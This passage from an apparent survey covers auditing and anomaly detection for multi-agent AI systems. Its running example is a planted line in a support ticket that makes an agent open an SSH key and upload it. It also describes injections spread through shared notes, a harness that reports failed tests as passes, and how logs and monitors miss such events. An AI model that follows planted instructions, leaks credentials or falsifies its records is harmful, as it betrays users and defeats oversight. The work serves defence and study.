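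AgentLoupe traced the scheduled job back to the conversation that created it. It also handled a second case, in which one session wrote a malicious instruction into a project file and a later session read and followed it. Bao and colleagues did not run AgentSight on either attack, but they argue from its design that it would lose the connection, which is plausible given its process filter and short time window. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured how often AgentLoupe's numbers spread to unrelated events or fail to reach related ones.

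### Context inside and reach outside

Framework records give more context than kernel records. The framework's entry for E6 identifies the reader, the task and the delegation, while a kernel record identifies only a process and a path. Records captured outside the framework cover more activity, but someone then has to match them to an agent. If two reader agents in the same process open the same log file within half a second, AgentSight's three clues may not be enough to tell them apart.

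Wang and colleagues found that most of the logging methods they surveyed work inside the agent framework. Their discussion names four that capture events at an outside boundary, including AgentSight and a delegation gateway by Mishra and colleagues. Only two of the four also record rich context from inside the framework. Agent-Sentry intercepts an agent before security-sensitive tool calls, and the other method adds protocol and system operations to a step-by-step record of the agent's work.

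Combining the sources would help most with the script version of the theft. The framework's record would connect the command to ticket 4812, and the kernel's record would show the file and the upload. A disagreement between the two records is also evidence, because it means at least one is incomplete or wrong.

### Completeness, authenticity and accuracy

A record can be trustworthy in one respect and not in another. It is complete if it contains every event of the relevant kind in the period. It is authentic if it comes from the writer it names and nobody has changed it since. It is accurate if its entries match what happened. The ticket log would be incomplete if it lacked E7, inauthentic if an intruder later changed the path in E6, and inaccurate if the web tool had logged "ok" for an upload that the outside server refused.

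The monitored program's own log is weak evidence of what the program did, because anything that corrupts the program can also make the log incomplete or inaccurate. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of agent harnesses, the programs that call tools on a model's behalf and record what happened. It found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those with several tool calls at once. The tested version saved neither the reply nor the rejection. These omissions occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one model, without any attacker, and the logs looked orderly.

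Careful readers often miss such faults. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 logs and gave the altered and original versions to separate readers. The language model with the best balance of hits and false alarms flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered logs and 10 per cent of the originals.

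The researchers then kept a second record, outside the harness, of the processes that started, the files that changed, and all traffic between the harness and the model. Software compared this record with the harness's own log. An entry found only in the outside record pointed to an omission, and an entry found only in the harness's log pointed to an invention or a change. The researchers fixed the rules before the runs began, and the method found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, although it reported SWE-agent's genuine omissions in 15 of them. This is strong evidence for keeping a second record outside the harness, but the test covered only three harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes.

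An outside record can still be inaccurate. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues had a harness report a failed software test as a pass before the result reached the model or the record of model traffic, so that record contained the false result too. The record of processes contained the failed test's exit code (the number a program returns when it ends), which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

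Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* why a log that an agent writes itself cannot show that it is complete. Suppose a firm claims that every email its agent sent had an approval, and the agent's log lists two approved emails. The agent may have sent only those two, or also sent a third without approval and left it out. The log is the same in both cases, so no analysis of the log alone can confirm the claim. This is true even if the agent never invents an entry.

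A second record may reveal the gap without explaining it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' invented examples, the agent's log lists three emails and the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log entry may have been lost, or a person may have used the same account. To settle the question, the gateway would also have to record which program sent each email.

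The same caution applies to human approvals. In another of these examples, the agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching confirmation. The log is evidence that the window recorded a confirmation under the user's account, but not that the user authorised that recipient and attachment or understood what they were confirming.

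### What signing and append-only storage add

Many audit systems protect their logs with a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, gives a typical design. Each row *i* stores a hash computed from the previous row's hash, its own position and its contents:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, contentsᵢ)

If an intruder changes the path in E6, a check reveals the edit because the row's hash no longer matches, and every later hash depends on it. The hashes cover fingerprints of the text instead of the stored copy, so an operator can erase private text after a set period and still verify the chain. For example, an operator could remove the stolen key from the log and keep the proof that the reader opened it.

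An intruder who controls the whole database can replace every row and recompute every hash. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets operators store the latest hash in an outside system, so that a rewritten log will not match it. Append-only storage accepts new entries but no changes, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that such a log does not by itself remove the need to trust the operator, who may also control the storage. A digital signature ties the log to the holder of a signing key, but if the agent's own program holds the key, an intruder who takes over the program can sign false entries.

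All of these methods protect a record after it is written, but they do not make it complete or accurate. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system that anchors agents' logs to a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness called aider, then made aider omit a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified all 28 false logs, but the outside record exposed them all.

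They also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept append-only logs but wrote those logs themselves. A language model did this audit, quoting the relevant code, and a model from another company agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts.

### The agent's stated reasoning

A model's explanation of a step, such as that it needed the key at E5 to verify credentials, can give an investigator a lead, but it is still the agent's own report. It may be accurate, or it may sound plausible but have little to do with why the model opened the key.

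Capturing the explanation outside the agent does not solve this. Zheng and colleagues call the model traffic an "intent stream", but their probes capture only what the model wrote and received. Dai and colleagues more carefully treat their own outside record as proof that the agent produced certain words, not that the words are true. The language models they used as readers often failed to make this distinction, and overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

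An investigator can test an agent's explanation by running the ticket task repeatedly with and without the planted line. If the reader opens the key only when the line is present, that is evidence about the cause that does not depend on what the agent wrote. Sometimes the log records actions but no readable explanation to test, because some model providers return reasoning in encrypted form, as Bühler and colleagues note.

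## Linking events across agents

Agents that work on the same task may run in separate programs and write separate records. Software has to join those records before an investigator can follow the task from one agent to the next, and it does so mainly by matching identifiers that the agents' programs pass along with each request.

### How identifiers travel

Each span carries its task's trace identifier, a span identifier of its own and, as its parent identifier, the span identifier of the operation that started it. Pei recommends reusing the identifiers of Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. Under this standard, a program sends its trace identifier and current span identifier to the next program in a request header called `traceparent`. If the orchestrator and the reader in the ticket example run in separate programs, the identifiers travel as follows:

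1. The user's request arrives without identifiers, so the orchestrator's instrumentation creates a trace identifier, T, and a span for E1 with no parent.
2. For the model call at E2, it creates a new span with the trace identifier T and the parent E1.
3. When the orchestrator calls the reader, its instrumentation puts T and E1's identifier in the request header.
4. The reader's instrumentation reads the header and starts E3 with the trace identifier T and the parent E1.
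5. The reader's model and tool calls, E4 to E8, copy T and record E3 as their parent.
6. Both programs send their spans to a collector, which groups them by T and places each one under its parent, whatever order they arrive in.

The result is a tree:

```
E1  invoke_agent: orchestrator
├── E2  chat
└── E3  invoke_agent: reader
    ├── E4  execute_tool: get_ticket
    ├── E5  chat
    ├── E6  execute_tool: read_file
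    ├── E7  execute_tool: http_request
    └── E8  chat
```

The tree leaves out the orchestrator's span for the outgoing call. OpenTelemetry recommends marking such a span `CLIENT` when the other agent runs in a different process, and allows `INTERNAL` when both agents run in the same process. A `CLIENT` span therefore marks a place where identifiers had to pass from one process to another and could have been lost.

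### When a hand-off drops the identifier

Suppose the orchestrator's request passes through a message queue that forwards the text and discards the header. The reader's instrumentation finds no trace identifier, so it creates a new one and records E3 without a parent. Neither program reports an error. The collector holds two traces that look complete, one with E1 and E2 and the other with E3 to E8.

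An investigator who starts from the upload at E7 can still find the ticket's text at E4, including the planted line. She can no longer establish whose request started the reader's run, or whether the orchestrator passed the reader's answer to other agents. If she starts from the user's request instead, E2 shows the model's call to the reader, but not which of the reader's runs followed. Times and ticket numbers may suggest a match, but if three people asked for a summary of ticket 4812 in the same minute, the records could fit all six ways of pairing the requests with the runs. A tail sampler also treats the two halves as separate traces, so it may keep the one containing the theft and discard the one containing the request that led to it.

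Even intact identifiers help little if another organisation runs the next agent and does not share its spans. A2A (Agent-to-Agent) is a protocol that lets one agent ask another to do work. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) explains that agents using A2A publish their capabilities but need not reveal their plans, tools or prompts. It adds that production systems will need better audit trails than the protocol guarantees. If an outside firm ran the reader, the investigator's tree could end at E3. Pei also warns against treating a trace identifier from another organisation as proof of identity, since anyone who has seen T can copy it into a header.

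### Event graphs

A tree gives each event at most one parent, which often does not match how agents work. When a lead agent writes a report from the findings of three subagents, the report depends on all three (a join), but its span has only the lead agent's span as its parent. A tree also omits how retries are related. If the reader's first upload had timed out and the reader had tried again, both uploads would be children of E3, and the tree would not show that the second was a retry of the first.

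When agents interact through shared storage, their traces can be left unconnected. Suppose the reader also saves a note in a shared folder, telling agents to post their keys to status.example.net before each deployment. The next morning, a deployment agent working for a different user reads the note and posts its own key. Because the agents exchanged no request, no header carried an identifier between them, and the second theft appears in a separate trace. Agents can also use shared storage to talk to each other, as they did on a message board during the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

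An event in an event graph can have any number of incoming links, each labeled with the kind of connection. In the deployment case, a link from the event where the reader agent wrote the note to the event where the deployment agent read it would let an investigator trace the second theft back to ticket 4812. Pei's format has a field for several parent events, and event types for reading and writing stored data and for recovery attempts. OpenTelemetry's spans can also hold links to spans in other traces. With either format, some software has to detect that the two agents used the same note, as AgentLoupe does for files.

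The links in a graph vary in quality. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, PROV-AGENT builds its graph from the recorded history of the data, Graph of Trace relies on dependencies that the agents report, and FALAT infers from the log which errors led to others. An inferred link can be wrong even when every event in the log is accurate, so a graph should label each link with how it was obtained.

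### Before in time, caused by and responsible for

People often read a link between two events as a statement about order, cause and responsibility at once, but these need different evidence.

Order seems the simplest, because events have timestamps. But clocks on different machines disagree. If the reader's clock runs five seconds slow, it stamps E3 as 10:01:58, two seconds before the user made the request. In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order that does not depend on clocks. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, if any of these conditions holds:

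- *a* and *b* occur in the same process and *a* comes first.
- *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt.
- There is an event *c* such that *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*.

Two different events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. The orchestrator sent the request that the reader received, so E1 comes before E3 whatever the clocks show. In Pei's draft, causal links also take precedence over clock time, and sequence numbers order only the events of a single actor.

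If *a* → *b*, then *a* could have influenced *b*. If the two events are concurrent, neither could have influenced the other, provided the log covers every channel between them. A log that omits file reads would make the reader's note and the deployment agent's theft look concurrent, even though the note led to the theft.

Causation is a stronger claim than order in time. For most investigations, *a* caused *b* if *b* would not have happened without *a*. If the reader had checked the date just before it opened the key at E6, the check would have come before E6 without causing it, because the reader would have opened the key anyway. A parent identifier does not establish the cause either. E6's parent is E3, where the reader received a harmless instruction to summarise a ticket, but the line that led it to open the key arrived at E4, which the tree shows as a sibling of E6.

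Responsibility depends on what each party was supposed to do, and Pei proposes rules for assigning it. If an agent faithfully carries out a faulty instruction, the agent that gave the instruction is the main candidate. If an agent departs from a valid instruction, that agent is responsible. A checker that exposes a fault is not its source, though one that misses a detectable fault may have contributed. By these rules, the ticket-reading agent is responsible for the theft, because the orchestrator's instruction was valid. That answer helps an engineer who needs to know which component to fix, but it leaves out the outsider who planted the line and whoever gave the agent access to SSH keys.

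### Delegation and identity

To assign responsibility, an investigator needs to know which agent acted, on whose behalf and with whose permissions. A trace may identify the agent but not whom it acted for or whose permissions it used. Mishra and Sharad's gateway attaches a delegation identifier to each tool call. They define a delegation as lasting authority that a person or service gives to an agent. A delegation can cover many traces, and one trace can contain work under several delegations.

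In one example from Mishra and Sharad, an agent reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary and writes a report. Each of the five actions has its own trace. Grouping the actions by time gives one task, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by trace gives five. Mishra and Sharad prove that the correct grouping cannot always be recovered from the log. If nothing in the log depends on the delegation, any two assignments of events to delegations produce the same log. The proof assumes that the log lacks the necessary information, so the practical question is how inaccurate guessed groupings are.

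The paper tests this on simulated workloads. Grouping by trace recovered a median of 6 per cent of a delegation's events when agents worked on several systems in parallel, and 4 per cent when they retried often. In a third workload, where agents started subagents, it typically recovered everything, but only because the simulation happened to give each delegation one connected trace. Grouping by time windows had a median recall of 100 per cent, but recall does not fall when a method includes other people's events. The gateway scored perfectly because it is designed to recover every event it covers, so the score is not an experimental finding. The paper's text and results table differ on which of the simpler methods produced some of the figures.

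The gateway creates an identifier when an authenticated user delegates a task, and links any further delegation to the one before it. In the ticket example, the user's delegation to the orchestrator would be *d*₁, and the orchestrator's delegation to the reader would be *d*₂, with *d*₁ as its parent. If the file tool were behind the gateway, E6 would carry *d*₂. An investigator could then follow the theft back to the user even if the queue had dropped the trace identifier. If the queue had also dropped the delegation identifier, the gateway's "unknown" entry would at least show that a link was missing.

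A link to *d*₁ shows whose authority the reader was using, but not what that person wanted. Mishra and Sharad state that actions caused by a planted instruction still fall under the delegation in force. The record of a theft would therefore include the user who asked for a summary, even though she knew nothing about the theft.

An agent can also pass on permissions when it delegates a task. The gateway in *Bounded Agents* (2026) holds a signed statement of what the session may do and narrows it each time one agent delegates to another. If the orchestrator had passed on only the right to read ticket 4812, the gateway would have refused the file read. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) covers agents that belong to different operators and share no gateway. Each agent signs its delegation decisions and links them cryptographically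 to the previous agent's. Signatures alone would reveal impersonation or altered messages, but an outside auditor needs the links to rebuild the whole chain of delegations.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Failure attribution is the search for the agent and step that caused a task to fail. Much of the research on it uses Who&When, a dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems on questions that required tools such as a web browser. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, but 58 of the runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents.

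The dataset defines an agent's mistake in a failed run as a decisive error if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to follow, would have made the run succeed. If a run has more than one such mistake, the label goes to the earliest. Three experts spent about 84 hours assigning these labels, using the logs and the websites the agents had visited. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

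The researchers then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2 per cent of cases. Random guessing, averaged in the same way, would score about 21 per cent for agents and 12 per cent for steps. For the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero.

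Agent accuracy is the easier measure because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, an agent may act many times in one run. A method can name the right agent but the wrong step. In the ticket example, the reader accounts for six of the eight events, so naming it still leaves most of the log to search.

Later methods do considerably better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared several of them on Who&When:

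| Method | Right agent, all runs | Right step, all runs | Right step, Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted directly | 44.6% | 16.3% | 12.1% |
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| CORRECT | 62.5% | 41.9% | 20.7% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.3% | 50.0% | 31.0% |

CORRECT gives a language model patterns from earlier failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose DuoTrace, which uses an anomaly detector to select the most unusual fifth of the steps and passes these to the model with their parent and child steps. DuoTrace improved all six methods they combined it with, probably because it reduced the irrelevant text in the model's input. Combined with CORRECT, it had the highest overall scores in the comparison, but still missed the step that caused the failure in half of the runs. FAMAS compares repeated runs of the same task and scores how strongly each action is associated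 with failure. It found the step more often than DuoTrace with CORRECT on the Magentic-One runs, which have longer logs. The averages in this comparison, unlike the 2025 averages, give every run equal weight, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.

Other results are harder to compare. *StepFinder* (2026), which treats a log as a sequence and gives each step an error score, reports more than three times the step accuracy of step-by-step reading on the Magentic-One runs, but the accuracy of step-by-step reading was very low. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6 per cent accuracy for agents and 63.9 per cent for steps, but on data other than Who&When.

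Benchmarks also differ in which step they count as correct, so the same answer could be right on one and wrong on another. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the correct step as the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails. Suppose an agent picks the wrong source at step 3, and a reviewer with the last chance to catch the mistake approves it at step 9. The answer is step 3 under Who&When's definition, because correcting that step would have saved the run, but step 9 under the newer one, because the run was still recoverable until then.

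All of these methods start from a failed task, but in the ticket task the user received a correct summary, so *Z* = 0 and there is no failure to attribute. To use these methods on a security incident, someone would first have to define failure differently, for example as a key leaving the machine.

### Re-running with one step changed

The experts who labelled Who&When had to judge from a log what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the dataset's cases in *DoVer* and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. GPT-4o matched the labelled step 24 per cent of the time on the uncertain cases and 44 per cent on the rest, so some of its apparent errors may be faults in the labels.

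DoVer uses a language model to split the log into separate attempts and propose a faulty step in each. It tests each guess by restoring the system to that point, editing the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent, and letting the run continue. DoVer runs each edit three times. It counts the guess as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents mostly followed the edit but made little or no progress.

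DoVer changes the suspected step while keeping everything before it the same, which gives stronger evidence than a judgement from the log. The log records only what happened, so a reader has to imagine how the task would have gone otherwise. In one case, the model attributed the failure to a web-browsing agent not finding a data file, although the agent had already opened it. The agent followed a new instruction to open the file, but the task still failed, so DoVer rejected the explanation.

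Ma and colleagues made 234 edits to test guesses across three sets of question-answering tasks. They validated 49 guesses, partly validated 16, refuted 46 and found 123 inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction. One agent, told to go to the bottom of a page, had no tool for doing so and scrolled down once. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

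Even a validated guess may be wrong, because agents vary from run to run and a failed task may succeed the next time without any edit. If unedited runs succeeded 30 per cent of the time, a useless edit would have about a 22 per cent chance of passing the two-out-of-three test (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). Rerunning the agents from the same point without the edit would show how often they succeed by chance. Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same run, so a successful edit identifies one place where the run could have been saved, not necessarily the only cause of the failure.

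An investigator comparing runs of the ticket task with and without the planted line could likewise restart the reader just after E4, so that everything else before that point stays the same. She would need an isolated copy of the system and a worthless key, because repeating E7 on the real system would post the real key again. She would also need the reader's saved state from that point. Ma and colleagues could not replay the logs published with Who&When, which contain only the agents' messages, so they had to collect new failures with the full state saved at each step.

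## Anomaly detectors that learn normal behaviour

No one can investigate the ticket theft until that run is found among thousands of ordinary ones. An anomaly detector is meant to find it without a description of the attack, usually by learning from earlier runs.

### Scoring by improbability

Denning's test measures how far a number lies from its mean, but a tool name has no mean. A more general anomaly score measures how improbable an event is under the baseline. For an event *x* in a context *c*, such as the step before it, a common choice is the event's surprise:

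*s*(*x*) = −log₂ *P*(*x* | *c*)

The unit is the bit. An event that happens half the time scores 1 bit, and each further bit halves the probability.

The detector raises an alert when a score exceeds a threshold, which an operator can set as a quantile of past scores. If the threshold is the 99th percentile, at most 1 per cent of past events scored above it, and the same should hold for future events as long as the agents behave as before. The quantile therefore limits the number of alerts, but recall depends on how improbable the unsafe events are.

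A single-event anomaly is improbable in any context, such as a support agent opening an SSH key for the first time. A contextual anomaly is improbable only in the context where it occurs. For example, a deployment agent may restart servers every day during releases, but a restart on a night without a release would be unusual. In a collective anomaly, each event is ordinary but the combination is improbable. For example, a support agent that normally looks up one customer record per ticket might look up 400 during a single ticket.

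### A detector worked by hand

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an operator has records of 1,000 occasions on which the reader agent fetched a ticket, and counts what it did next:

| Next step | Past count | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a summary | 940 | 0.940 | 0.09 bits |
| Run a search | 59 | 0.059 | 4.08 bits |
| Read a file | 1 | 0.001 | 9.97 bits |

To set the threshold at the 99th percentile, the operator sorts the 1,000 past scores and takes the 990th, which belongs to a search. Only one file read scores higher, so the detector would have raised one alert in the whole period. At the 90th percentile, the threshold drops to the score of a summary, and the detector also flags every search, which brings the total to 60 alerts. No threshold gives ten alerts, because the scores take only three values.

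The reader's theft of the key at E6 scores about 10 bits and sets off an alert. A harmless run in which the reader opens a log file mentioned in the ticket does the same, because this detector uses only the type of step. Adding the file's path to the baseline would separate the two cases, but most log files would then count as new because the reader has never opened their paths. Grouping paths by directory is a compromise, but someone has to choose the groups.

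The score for a file read also rests on a single past event. A 95 per cent confidence interval for its true frequency runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, which corresponds to scores from roughly 15 bits down to 7.5. The problem is worse for a step that has never occurred, because its estimated probability is zero and its surprise is infinite. The usual fix is smoothing, which adds a small amount to every count. If the operator allows for a fourth step, a web request, and adds one to each count, a web request scores 9.97 bits and a file read drops to 8.97. These scores depend heavily on whether the operator adds one or, say, a tenth.

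A detector can find collective anomalies by adding up the surprise of all the steps in a run. A run with five searches after five ticket fetches then scores about 20 bits, but so does a run with 230 ordinary summaries, because their small scores accumulate. Unless the detector divides the total by the number of steps or compares runs of similar length, it will mostly flag long runs.

### LumiMAS: execution features and message meaning

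Real detectors use richer data than a table of counts. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found nine studies of anomaly detection in agent runs. Some convert each log into numbers and learn from earlier runs, while one looks for fixed signs of trouble, such as a sequence of calls that keeps repeating with nearly the same content. Others give a language model the log and the task's goals or safety requirements and have it judge the run. By their count, only four of the nine work online, meaning while the agent is still running.

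One of those four, *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026), learns from both the mechanics of a run and its text. It describes each agent's part in a run with 35 numbers, including its duration, token use, failed tool calls and repeated actions. A separate model converts every reply from the agents' language models into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, so replies with similar meanings have similar numbers.

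LumiMAS then uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and try to rebuild it:

1. One autoencoder learns to rebuild the execution features of normal runs, and another learns to rebuild the meanings of their messages.
2. A third takes the compressed versions from the first two, joins them and learns to rebuild the result.
3. For a new run, the difference between the input and the rebuilt version is the anomaly score. A run unlike those in the training data should come out badly rebuilt.

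This reconstruction error is a proxy for improbability, not a probability itself. Solomon and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, instead of using the quantile described above. They calculated the score on a validation set in which half the runs contained failures. An operator without labelled failures cannot set a threshold this way and may get worse results.

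The researchers simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each of seven applications and tested LumiMAS on sets of 200 logs, half of them with failures. They compared it with several methods, including LogBERT, which learns the usual order of event types, and a judge that gives GPT-4o each agent's input and output. These are the results for the combined autoencoder and the judge on applications built with the CrewAI framework:

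| Failure | LumiMAS: recall | LumiMAS: false positive rate | GPT-4o judge: recall | GPT-4o judge: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's input | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| Poisoned reference data | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

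LumiMAS had an average recall of 77 per cent and an average false positive rate of 27 per cent. That is the lowest average false positive rate in the comparison, but it is still high for a security team. If one run in a hundred contained a failure, about 97 of every 100 alerts would be false at these rates. GPT-4o, the judge in the comparison, is a 2024 model, and a current model might do better.

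The averages hide large differences between types of failure. LumiMAS's best result was on the web-page attack, which lured an agent into following one deceptive link after another. The attack changes the length and structure of a run, and LogBERT, which ignores the text, detected it slightly better. The ticket theft adds only a file read and a web request, so the result on the web-page attack is weak evidence that LumiMAS would catch it. On poisoned reference data, the combined autoencoder flagged normal runs more often than poisoned ones. The autoencoder for messages alone did better, with a recall of 71 per cent and a false positive rate of 28 per cent. A version that joined the two kinds of data before compressing them also did better than the combined autoencoder. Each type of failure came from a different application, so some of the variation may be due to the applications.

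LumiMAS produces a decision in 0.057 seconds on average, against 8.4 seconds for the fastest method that uses a language model, and uses no tokens. Training takes about 1.1 hours on an ordinary processor. The tests used logs of whole runs, so the 0.057 seconds covers only the time to reach a decision once the log is available. The tests don't show how early in a run LumiMAS could detect a problem.

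### Manipulation classified as hallucination

After an alert, LumiMAS passes the log to a language model that assigns it to one of six classes: benign, bias, hallucination, two kinds of prompt injection, and poisoned data. A "benign" verdict cancels the alert, which removed about 60 per cent of the false positives on average. The classifier recognised 95 per cent of normal runs and 78 per cent of biased ones.

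The classifier did poorly on attacks, often misclassifying deliberate manipulation as ordinary hallucination. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to the similar traces the two leave, since an agent that follows a planted instruction and an agent that makes something up both produce plausible text that strays from the task. An attack may look like a mistake from the agent's output alone, so an investigator would have to find the attacker's text in the agent's input.

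The wrong label matters because different people handle the two problems. An engineer who receives an alert marked "hallucination" may adjust a prompt and close the case, leaving the attacker's web page or document in place. A team could send every anomalous run that read outside content to security staff, whatever its label, but the classifier would then save less time than intended.

### TraceAegis: hierarchies of tool calls

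LumiMAS needs the agents' messages, which an operator may not have recorded. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses only each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, all of which a gateway can log. Its main example is a clinic agent that reads a patient's symptoms and recommends departments.

A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may consult them in either order. A detector that memorised whole sequences would treat the two orders as different behaviours. TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels. The tools that read and analyse symptoms come first, and the departments share a lower level because their order does not matter. It then cuts each past sequence into units that run from the top level to a single department. The sequence "read symptoms, analyse symptoms, orthopaedics, psychiatry" yields two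 units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.

Next, a language model summarises the units into rules. If past patients with knee pain and those with arm pain went to orthopaedics, the rule lists both symptoms as conditions for that department. TraceAegis first checks a new run for units that have never appeared before. If it finds none, it checks whether the units' conditions hold. A run in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic would fail this second check. The first check amounts to the simplest possible anomaly score, in which a single earlier appearance makes a unit normal.

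For testing, Liu and colleagues built the clinic agent and a second agent for company purchasing, and collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs of each. Half the abnormal runs contained unfamiliar sequences, and the rest followed familiar sequences with the wrong content. The comparison was with five language models that judged the runs without TraceAegis:

| Model | Clinic: model alone | Clinic: with TraceAegis | Purchasing: model alone | Purchasing: with TraceAegis |
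|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The figures are F1 scores. TraceAegis improved every model, mainly by finding more anomalies. It sometimes also raised more false alarms. For example, Gemma's precision on purchasing fell from 98 to 77 per cent. With DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic agent, precision and recall were both about 96 per cent. Together with the reported accuracy, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 3 per cent.

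The hierarchy accounts for much of the gain. When the researchers removed it, DeepSeek's F1 score on the clinic agent dropped from 0.97 to 0.76. Without it, the language model merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into one confused rule that left out the oncology visit.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent that searches for software vulnerabilities, using attacks staged by an internal team. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 runs with altered sequences. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a public repository made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. No single step looked malicious, so the attack is a good case for checking the order of steps. Liu and colleagues report no false positive rate for the company trial, and the paper's main text gives no figures for delay or computing resources used. Both test agents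 and the company's agent follow a fixed workflow. A research agent, whose valid paths vary more, would produce many more unfamiliar units.

### SentinelAgent: a graph with a language-model overseer

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a system as a graph in which agents and tools are nodes, and messages and tool calls are the links between them. It builds one graph from the configuration, containing every interaction the system allows, and another from the events of each run, which it collects through standard tracing software.

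One language model then checks the nodes for attempts to override an agent's instructions and for invented tool calls. Another checks the links to see whether messages between agents still serve the user's goal. SentinelAgent also compares each path through the graph with a library of known attack paths. If a path matches, SentinelAgent repeats the node and link checks with stricter settings. If these still find nothing wrong, it passes the case to a person.

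SentinelAgent was tested on only two case studies. The first is an email assistant with three agents, which sort, summarise and answer messages. In one attack, an email asked the assistant to forward a malicious link to a third person, and the assistant did. In another, a stranger asked what the user was doing, and the assistant checked the calendar and replied that he was at dinner with his wife. Both attacks followed the same paths as legitimate replies, so the graph's shape could not separate them from normal use, and detection depended on checking the content.

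The second case study used Magentic-One, which also produced many of the long logs in the Who&When dataset. According to a text file, the only way to see its contents was to run it as a program. The agents ran it, and the program uploaded a settings file to an outside server.

He and colleagues report that SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both systems. They give no recall, false positive rate or measured overhead, and do not compare it with any other detector. The case studies therefore show that the design can produce a useful explanation of an attack, but not how often it would miss one or interrupt ordinary work. He and colleagues acknowledge that maintaining the graph could be costly for large systems, and that the overseer is itself a language model and can be misled by hostile text.

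### What destabilises a baseline

Baselines go out of date in conventional software too. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on analysing software logs with language models, attributes the constant change in logs to software updates, configuration changes and differences between deployments. In agent systems, prompts and models can also change.

A new agent has no history for a detector to learn from, and a short history can omit rare but legitimate actions. If an agent legitimately reads a file once in 1,000 steps on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that its first 1,000 steps include no file read (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The operator would need about 3,000 steps to have a 95 per cent chance of recording one, which would take two months at 50 steps a day.

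Simulated runs can supply the missing history, as they did for LumiMAS, but the operator pays for thousands of runs and has to guess what real users will ask. The operator can also use the baseline of a similar agent, though Solomon et al. expect this to work only when the two applications behave very similarly. SentinelAgent needs no history because a language model infers each agent's expected behaviour from its role and tools, and security experts then correct the result. He et al. concluded that treating every path outside the predicted ones as an attack would cause too many false alarms. Their approach takes expert time for each new system, and the experts can still overlook a legitimate use.

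**An update to a model, prompt or tool** can immediately make a baseline wrong. Solomon and colleagues tested two changes to a trip-planning application without retraining the detector. When they reworded one agent's description but kept its meaning, the false positive rate rose only from 25 to 27 per cent. When they gave the agents a new tool for checking the weather, the rate rose to 89 per cent. Recall also reached 100 per cent, because the detector flagged nearly everything.

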